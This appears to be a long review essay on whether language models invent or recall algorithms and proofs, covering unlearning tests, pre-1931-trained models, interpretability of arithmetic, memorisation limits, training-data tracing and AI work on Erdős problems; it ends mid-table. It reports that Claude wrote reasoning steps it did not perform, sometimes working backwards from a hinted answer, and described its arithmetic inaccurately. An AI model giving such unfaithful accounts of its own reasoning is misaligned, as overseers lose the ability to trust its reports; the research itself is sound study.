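- Kadane's algorithm finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum in a single pass.
- The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the shortest routes between all pairs of places by allowing one more stopover at a time.

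However, a model that still had the knowledge but had learned not to show it would also have a forgetting rate of 100%. The judge had to count an algorithm as forgotten whenever an answer gave too little information to tell, and the multiple-choice questions included the option "I am not sure". A stricter test would remove that option and make the model choose one of four answers. If it chose correctly more than a quarter of the time, it would still have some of the knowledge.

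The questions could also differ more from those used in training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a test with two sets of questions that ask about the same scientific claims in different ways. The model unlearns one set, and the tester checks whether it has also forgotten the other. For an algorithm, the second set could ask the model to predict the next step of a program or find a bug in it, since a model may still be able to use a method it no longer describes.

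One published success shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has rebuilt an algorithm or recalled it. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, Qwen3 4B Thinking first submitted a program that treated every road as having length 1, and then a known method that was too slow. In the fourth round it wrote that it could meet the time limit "if we don't use a heap", and instead scanned all the remaining places for the nearest one. A heap is a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item, and the textbook version of Dijkstra's algorithm uses one, so the mention of a heap may have been left over from that version. But it could also have come from Prim's algorithm, which the model had retained. Prim's algorithm finds the set of roads with the smallest total length that connects every place, and often uses a heap in a very similar way.

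Even if unlearning removed Dijkstra's algorithm completely, a model that still knew Prim's could rebuild it by changing only what it compares, from the length of the next road to the total distance from the start. Yang (2025) proposed in *Unlearning as Ablation* that a result be removed together with everything from which it follows too easily, before testing whether a model can derive it again. Zhao and colleagues removed one algorithm at a time and left its relatives in place, so their successes show at most that a model can rebuild a method from closely related ones, as people often do when they invent things.

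A distillation experiment in the earlier version gives some further evidence against hidden memory. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned Qwen3 4B Thinking. Knowledge that never appears in those outputs is less likely to survive this training, but the distilled model could still solve the same set of algorithms as the unlearned one.

### Were the failures really inability?

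The training may also have taught the models to avoid the right idea. When scoring answers about Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge withheld the reward from any answer that correctly described its main steps, even if the model presented them as a fresh derivation. It also withheld the reward from answers suggesting that a heap or Prim's algorithm could solve shortest-route problems. In the recovery test, the model then had to derive those same steps afresh.

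A published failure fits this explanation. The same Qwen model considered the key idea, processing places in order of their current distance, but dismissed it because "that's for Prim's algorithm". It kept submitting the slow method until the last round, when it suggested that the required speed was a mistake in the problem.

The researchers answer this objection with the hint results. Given step-by-step hints, the unlearned models did nearly as well on average as the originals, and Qwen3 4B Instruct did slightly better. So the models could still write such programs, and they did not refuse to write the forbidden algorithm when someone described it to them. But this doesn't fully settle the objection, because a hint puts the idea in the prompt, and a model that avoids an idea in its own reasoning may still follow it when a user supplies it.

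One exception to the averages is Manacher's algorithm, which finds the longest stretch of text that reads the same in both directions. With step-by-step hints, Qwen3 4B Thinking succeeded in 99.2% of attempts before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards, so the unlearning damaged something that a full description could not restore. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same model succeeded in every attempt at this task after unlearning. The researchers changed other details between the two versions, but they also ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they repeated it.

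### Blocking only the name

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed how much can depend on a single cue. They prevented the original models, without any unlearning, from writing the algorithm's name. At each step they set the probability of certain tokens to zero, such as those that begin "Dijkstra" and its common misspellings. The models' weights, and everything stored in them, stayed the same.

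Across four models, the success rate without hints fell by 23.2 percentage points on average. Coverage, the share of algorithms that a model recovers at least once, fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%. The table shows the two smaller models' success rates, in percent, on some of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Qwen3 4B Thinking, names allowed | Names blocked | Gemma 4 12B, names allowed | Names blocked |
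|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 96.9 |
| Dijkstra | 100.0 | 93.0 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Prim | 99.2 | 57.8 | 85.9 | 66.4 |
| Manacher | 94.5 | 18.0 | 94.5 | 29.7 |
| Stoer–Wagner | 69.5 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 0.0 |

The Stoer–Wagner algorithm splits a network into two parts by finding the set of links with the smallest total weight to cut. Qwen wrote the program when it could first write the algorithm's name. When the name was blocked, it added up the weights of the links at each point and returned the smallest total. This method fails on two triangles joined by a single link, for example. If every link has a weight of 1, it returns 2, but the correct answer is 1 because cutting the joining link is enough.

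So these models seem to recall some algorithms mainly by name, though they can write Euclid's or Dijkstra's without being given the name. This also weakens the evidence from failures after unlearning. Gemma failed all 128 attempts even though the Stoer–Wagner algorithm was still in its weights. If unlearning only broke the link between a problem and an algorithm's name, the model would also fail every attempt.

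Blocking names also does some general damage to the model. In Qwen, the list of blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm includes the names of other algorithms, such as Bellman–Ford and Prim, and single letters such as B and D. Across the four models, blocking names lowered scores by an average of 3.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 6.0 points on AIME 2025, where the model did not need the blocked names. Nearly all of the AIME loss came from the two small models. Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.2 points each on AIME, but their success at recovering algorithms still fell by 18 and 21 points. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

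### Is recovery an upper bound on invention?

Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent these algorithms. A model that never saw an algorithm should do no better than one that saw it and forgot it, because any leftover memory can only help. The model also gets help from the prompt, which states that a method with a certain speed exists. The original inventors had to find that out for themselves.

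The recovery rate is not a true upper bound, because unlearning did more than remove knowledge. It also trained the models not to derive the algorithm, and in at least one case it damaged their ability to follow instructions for it. Leftover memory raises the recovery rate and this training lowers it. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, so the 30.1% figure for Qwen3 4B Thinking could be too high or too low.

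One could estimate how much the unlearning training lowers a model's success by using the same training on an algorithm that doesn't exist, and then testing the model on real algorithms it has never unlearned. Any drop in its success would be a side effect of the training.

Even a sound bound would apply only to the models tested, which have 4 to 12 billion weights, and to the same number of attempts. The name-blocking experiment suggests that size matters. In it, the two small models recovered 16 and 18 of the 20 algorithms at least once, while the two larger ones recovered all 20 with a quarter as many attempts. The larger models may have invented more, or they may have had more ways to retrieve what they had stored. Either way, larger models may be able to recover the nine algorithms that small models never recovered after unlearning.

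### A model that has read nothing after 1930

Training a model only on old text avoids the problem of hidden memory, because the model never learns the method. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Neither digital computers nor Python existed then. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web pages, which include code.

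The researchers tested such pairs of models at increasing sizes on HumanEval. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 tries was correct. They published the results only as a chart whose scale ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. The old-text models did far worse than their web-trained counterparts but improved slowly with size.

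A hundred tries is a generous allowance. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it solves it at least once in 100 tries with probability:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A model that is right only 1% of the time would get credit 63% of the time.

All of talkie's correct solutions were single lines, such as a function that adds two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting one, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy", and talkie had to write the function that decodes the result. Talkie copied the encoding line and changed one plus sign to a minus.

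Levine and colleagues write that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The line contains two plus signs, and talkie changed the right one. But with 100 tries, a model that copies the example and sometimes alters a character could produce the same line by luck. To rule this out, a tester could compare how often talkie makes that change when prompted for decoding and when prompted for the same encoding again. If it understands the task, the change should be much more common when it is prompted for decoding.

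The comparison with the twin also has problems, because the two sets of training data differ in subject matter as well as date, as the talkie-lm project page warns. The old text also contains many scanning errors. In the researchers' tests, models trained on text from ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie's low scores may therefore be partly due to the subject matter and quality of its training text, and not just the absence of code.

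The style of a test's language also affects how well a model scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a similar model with 7 billion weights. They had several models choose the most sensible continuation of everyday scenes, first in the original wording and then in nineteenth-century prose. The rewriting raised their own model's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered that of the modern Qwen3 4B from 66.2% to 54.0%. A model trained on old text will therefore look less capable than it is when the test uses modern English, and Python is even further from anything it has read.

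### Later text that slips in

The researchers meant to train talkie only on text from before 1931, but some later text got through. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the 13-billion version has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later material can get in through modern editions of old books, which contain new introductions and footnotes. It can also come from some recent scanning software, which relies on language models and inserts modern facts into the text it transcribes.

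Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model to library records. A catalogue may list a journal under the year of its first issue, so a journal founded before 1913 can add volumes from decades later to the training data. Their model learned of the 1964 Civil Rights Act this way.

They also measured leaks in the chat version of talkie by asking about 719 events from before its cutoff and 1,025 from after it. Its answers met a strict standard, which required the right year and some further detail, for 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the later ones. They met a looser standard for 53.3% and 0.9%. The leak is small, but the questions cover famous historical events, so they don't test whether later material on programming leaked into the training data. A better check for the programming test would be to search the training data for program code and books on computing.

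Later training can also bring in modern knowledge. To make the chat version of talkie, Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, points out that this makes the chat model less pure than the base model. A test of invention should therefore use the base model.

### Teaching talkie to fix bugs

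In a follow-up, *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer who goes by ricdomolm describes giving talkie far more help by fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of software agents fixing bugs. It then solved an average of 20 out of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (4.48%) over five runs. ricdomolm reports in *talkie-web-coder* that the web-trained twin, after the same fine-tuning, solved an average of about 26 (5.75%) over three runs. The twin's results ranged from 23 to 31, so the difference could easily be chance.

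This shows that a model can learn to fix some real bugs without any code in its pretraining data, though it doesn't test invention, because the fine-tuning taught the model Python. Talkie's pretraining data can't have included the gold patches, so the model did not recall these fixes unless the fine-tuning records contained them. But both scores are very low, and a stronger web-trained model might gain much more from its pretraining data.

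Larger models of this kind would allow harder tests. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level successor in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. Other teams have used different cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and lists Ranke-4B, a model family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

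### Forgetting a method or never learning it

The two designs fail in nearly opposite ways.

| | Unlearning one method | Training only on old text |
|---|---|---|
| What the model still knows | Programming, modern mathematics and related algorithms | Nothing that appeared after the cutoff, apart from leaks |
| How it might still know the method | Training hid the knowledge without removing it | Misdated or edited documents, or modern chat training |
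| Why it might fail even if it could invent the method | Training taught it to avoid the idea | It lacks the background, or the test is in an unfamiliar language |

A model made to unlearn a method keeps almost all the related knowledge, which may account for too much of its success in rebuilding the method. Talkie lacks both the method and nearly all the related knowledge, so its failure to write Python is unsurprising. Success would be more impressive from Talkie than from an unlearned model, but its solutions so far are too simple to count as rebuilding an algorithm.

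A fairer test of talkie would leave out the programming language. Dijkstra published his algorithm in 1959, but people had been planning routes on maps long before. A tester could give the model a list of towns and distances in the style of an old railway guide and ask for a procedure that always finds the shortest route. Euclid's algorithm would be unsuitable because it is over two thousand years old and certainly appears in the training data.

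A third design would combine the advantages of both by removing one algorithm, and everything that gives it away, from modern training data and training a new model on the rest. Zhao and colleagues considered removing the algorithms from the training data, but retraining would have cost too much. Retraining may be affordable for a small model and a less common algorithm. The difficult part would be finding all the semantic duplicates, including programs that use the algorithm without naming it.

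## Looking inside the model and tracing answers to training documents

Two programs can give the same answers in different ways. One might add numbers below 100 by looking up each sum in a table of 10,000 entries, while another calculates it. You couldn't distinguish them by checking their answers to those sums, but you could by reading their code. Researchers who have a neural network's weights can similarly try to work out how it produces an answer. If they also have the training data, they can try to trace the answer to the documents that contributed to it.

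### A network that memorises first and calculates later

The clearest results come from small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks saw no digits. In one run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little ability on the other half until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to master it. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". For x³ + xy² + y, however, the networks only memorised, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

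Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network adds numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, the network turns them into 270° and 150°, for a total of 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and this total, and outputs the one with the highest score. Here the score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 3 o'clock and −1 for 8 o'clock.

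With 113 positions on the clock, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart, and their scores would be 1 and 0.998. The network therefore runs the calculation at five speeds, k, and adds the results. At speed k, each step of 1 turns the angle by k × 360/113 degrees:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If the five terms had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2. The actual network weights them unequally, and a weighted sum of this form accounts for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five speeds made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better.

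Knowing the procedure let them measure how far it had developed at each point in training. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five speeds. It falls as the general procedure improves.
- Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs without the five speeds. It stays low while the network relies on stored answers and rises as it comes to depend on the procedure.

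| Passes through the data | Accuracy on unseen pairs | What happens inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | The network memorises the training pairs and doesn't use the five speeds |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still low | The general procedure forms and gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Rises to nearly 100% | The network loses its stored answers |

Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network was already forming a general procedure, but a test on new pairs would suggest that it had only memorised. Failure on new tasks is therefore weak evidence that a network contains no general method.

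Weight decay seems to drive the change from stored answers to a general procedure, because it keeps shrinking the weights and the general procedure needs smaller ones. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint. Power and colleagues' network generalised without weight decay, but very late.

Researchers have since studied why networks find this procedure and whether they always do. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the speeds to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network come to dominate because of their random starting values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that different training settings could produce different mechanisms for the same task. Networks with the same perfect score can therefore use different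 methods, so researchers have to check each network separately.

### How large models add

A network trained on a single task may learn one neat procedure for it. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) verified the complete algorithm of a small transformer they had trained to add long numbers. Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods are less tidy.

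In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 8B. To find the parts involved in arithmetic, they gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one part's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer shifted, that part was involved. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure, and only about 1.5% of the neurons in the later layers were needed.

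Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron whose rule fits 226 − 68 makes 158 slightly more probable, and together they make it the most probable answer. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, and call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

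They then checked that the rules affect the answers. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that rule applies to. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because several other rules still applied. The model got some problems wrong even though plenty of rules applied to them, because those rules did too little to favour the right answer.

This method falls between a lookup table and a complete algorithm, because each rule covers many problems but the rules don't guarantee the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia saved throughout its training, and found the rules already in place in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, so the sequence in modular addition, where memorisation comes first, may not apply to large models.

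The results depend on how a model reads numbers. All four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might use another method. They also chose the categories of rules themselves, so they could have missed patterns that people don't readily recognise.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mixture of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for part of the network out of "features", units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features affected one another and the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

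- An approximate path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and gives a total near 92.
- A last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gives a total that ends in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, but it doesn't need a stored answer for each of the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. It also doesn't use the schoolbook method, which adds the last digits first and carries the 1.

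Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They attribute this to the model learning to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and learning to do arithmetic separately. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of whether it calculated or recalled an answer.

A model's written working can be misleading too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation inside the model. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, producing steps that led to the hinted value. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model's internal features matched the steps it wrote.

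The best evidence that the addition features are general comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it would if the model were adding rather than recalling a memorised citation. Addition features are also active in code. For the Python line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 supply an intermediate result of 9, and the model then gives 27.

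These are selected successes, as the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of the model's computation. Anthropic says a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words. A solution to a programming contest problem runs to hundreds of tokens, each with its own computation, so this kind of tracing can't yet show how a model wrote an entire program.

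### Separating memorised text from general skills

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate memorised material from general skills across a model's whole training data, rather than following one answer. It uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction.

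Reproducing a memorised text depends on precise values of the model's weights, so the loss on that text curves sharply along a few directions in weight space. Those directions differ from text to text. Suppose, for illustration, that one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for all thousand. The average curvature is then 0.1 for the first direction and 1 for the second. Directions with low average curvature should therefore contain more of the memorised material.

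Calculating exact curvature for a large model takes far too much computation, so Merullo and colleagues estimated it from the activity and error signals at each layer, using about 20 million tokens of text. They then removed the low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo 2 7B. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

| Task | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|
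| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit almost eliminated recitation, including of famous quotations that the researchers hadn't used to design it, but left reasoning largely unaffected. This is good evidence that recitation and reasoning depend on partly different directions in the weights. The separation is incomplete, because the edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect that some would return with further training.

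The fall in mathematics scores seems to come from errors in calculation, not in planning a solution. In one GSM8K problem, the original model worked out that three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep and gave a total of 260. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps but gave a total of 220.

Merullo and colleagues think the model may have memorised its sums, but they also suggest that exact calculation may need specialised directions that little other text uses. Nikankin and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 is useful for many sums but irrelevant to most text. Low average curvature is therefore a sign that few texts use a direction, but it does not prove that the direction stores particular texts. Similarly, if the edit damaged the model's ability to carry out an unusual algorithm, that would not prove the model had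 memorised particular texts.

Curvature is also less informative about single items than about a model as a whole. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators, using a related measure of how the loss changes with the input instead of the weights. This measure could identify when a model had started memorising its training images, but not how often the model had copied a particular image. For single images, the paper instead compares models trained with and without the image.

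### How much a model can store

A model has a limited number of weights, which limits how much it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704. The amount a model has memorised about a sequence x is:

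bits memorised = 704 − (−log₂ p(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives the sequence. If training has raised p(x) to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the model has stored 604 of the 704 bits.

As the researchers added sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so the extra precision added little to how much the models could memorise.

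If the figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. It could have stored only a tiny fraction of that text word for word.

But this limit applies to the total a model can memorise, and a benchmark is very small. Even at 10 bits for each of its 1.4 million tokens, the MATH test set would take 14 million bits, about 0.05% of the model's capacity. Limited capacity is therefore a good reason to think a model hasn't memorised everything it read, but not a reason to think it hasn't memorised a particular test.

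Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and only then began to improve on new text. One theory is that a model that has run out of room has to store what passages have in common. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so generalisation could account for every successful extraction. The researchers had carefully removed duplicates, so this result doesn't apply to benchmark items that appear many times in a model's training data.

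The figure of 3.6 bits isn't a constant of nature:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sets it beside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which treats grokking as a competition between the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise, measured only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight when its networks memorised random labels.
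- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. It reports 2.0 bits per weight for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and describes its estimates as lower bounds because training was short and partly learned sequences didn't count.

None of these differences would change the conclusion about MATH, which would fit easily even at 0.8 bits per weight.

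### Which documents influence an answer

Capacity doesn't show what a model used for a particular answer. Influence functions estimate, without any retraining, how much a training document raised or lowered the probability of an answer:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(x, θ) is the model's loss on document x. ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Training on x moves the weights along −∇L, so the document has a positive influence if that movement also makes the answer more probable. H is the curvature of the total training loss, and H⁻¹ corrects for weights moving further in flat directions than in steep ones.

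Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, and linear equations.

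In most comparisons, a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on answers to questions of the same type with different numbers. This wasn't true of the factual questions. Individual documents also usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones.

The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but almost never for the mathematical questions, even when the answer appeared elsewhere in the documents they had scored. For questions about slopes, the most influential documents often contained a formula or a piece of code for the calculation. Code in general was overrepresented both among the documents that most helped the mathematical answers and among those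 that most hindered them.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers. The pattern fits that explanation well, but the scores are rough estimates. The formula assumes that a small change in a document's weight predicts the effect of removing it. The researchers approximated the curvature, treated layers as independent and left out the weights of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They also scored only a sample of the pretraining data, because ranking all of it for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. A document with the exact question and answer could be outside the sample.

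In a smaller test of the method, removing the documents ranked most influential from a set of fine-tuning data and retraining the model lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This supports the ranking in general, though not the score of any one document. The scores also cover the whole written answer, so shared phrases such as "the slope is" may explain some of the similarity between questions.

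Adding procedural material and measuring the effect gives more direct evidence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract, structured data improved their later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. Since the abstract data has no real-world content, the gain can't come from stored answers to the later tasks. The result shows that models can carry procedures over from one kind of data to another, but not how often they do so when they solve a benchmark problem.

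### Matching an answer to its sources

Influence scores are too expensive for everyday use. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*, asks a simpler question: which parts of a model's output appear word for word in its training data? It searches trillions of tokens, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps:

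1. Split the model's output into tokens.
2. Starting from the beginning of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data.
3. Trim the runs so that they don't cut words in half.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The search is fast because the tool uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The tool can then find a phrase by binary search, which takes about 40 comparisons for a trillion positions.

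In one example, a short biography of the singer Celine Dion contains several runs of words that match training documents, including one that gives her birthplace. These matches don't show that the model copied any of those documents, because a run may be a common phrase. A model can also learn a method from a document without its answer sharing any long phrase with that document.

In code, renaming the variables makes such misses more likely. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could still find a snippet's source after renaming. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short pieces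 that also appear in many unrelated files.

The absence of a match is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not learn the program from its training data. A tester needs the broader searches for semantic duplicates to find renamed or rewritten sources.

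## Judging solutions to problems no one had solved

If a model solves an open problem, it can't have memorised the whole solution, because nobody had written one. Open problems are therefore a stricter test than contest problems written after the model's training cutoff, since contest writers design their problems to be solvable with familiar techniques. A tester still has to check whether the problem really was open and how much of the argument follows existing work.

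### Problems that only looked open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil's post has since been taken down, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) correctly describes the work as locating published solutions to ten problems. Finding published solutions is useful, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 could have proved the results itself.

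Others soon made the same mistake. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. Several AI systems also solved Problem 397, which turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

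Problem 728 is a stronger example of a new solution. Barreto and Price solved it in January 2026 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that nobody had found an earlier solution. But Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, so the model may have recalled most of the method even though it couldn't have recalled the solution.

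### What Google DeepMind found in 700 problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried every problem that Bloom's site marked as open in early December 2025. They used Aletheia, an agent that is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model and checks its own answers before people see them.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
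| Answers that Aletheia's checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct for the problem as worded | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers relied on a reading that Erdős didn't intend, which often made the problem trivial. Nine of the other 13 already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of these in the literature and worked out the other four before people found the published solutions. Of the four that seem new, two answer only part of a problem, and one follows immediately from published results. The team thinks none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

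Searching the literature took longer than checking the mathematics. The number of solutions thought to be new fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts kept searching. They found one earlier solution in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered a question of Erdős's. Four is an upper bound, because more earlier solutions may yet be found.

Feng and colleagues also read the logs of the four rediscoveries to check that Aletheia had not taken the solutions directly from the published papers. This check doesn't rule out that Aletheia learned the solutions in training, a possibility that was also hard to rule out when models rebuilt algorithms they had supposedly forgotten. The researchers call the danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing the source. Proof-checking software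 can't detect this, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one. Google could investigate further by searching Gemini's training data for the earlier solutions and for other texts that use the same arguments.

### Unpublished questions with withheld answers

First Proof, a project by academic mathematicians, avoids the problem of forgotten papers. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (February 2026). They had already solved each one but had never posted the answers, which they kept encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

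The first round did not control human help or the number of attempts. OpenAI says that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. Aletheia produced two answers to the seventh question. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as valid and the other as invalid because it contains a well-hidden error. Two such answers are less useful than one correct answer, since an expert has to work out which to trust.

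*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves on ten new questions and the systems had no human help. Two or three specialists refereed each answer without knowing which system had written it. In the table, an answer passes if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

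| System | Main model | Answers that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
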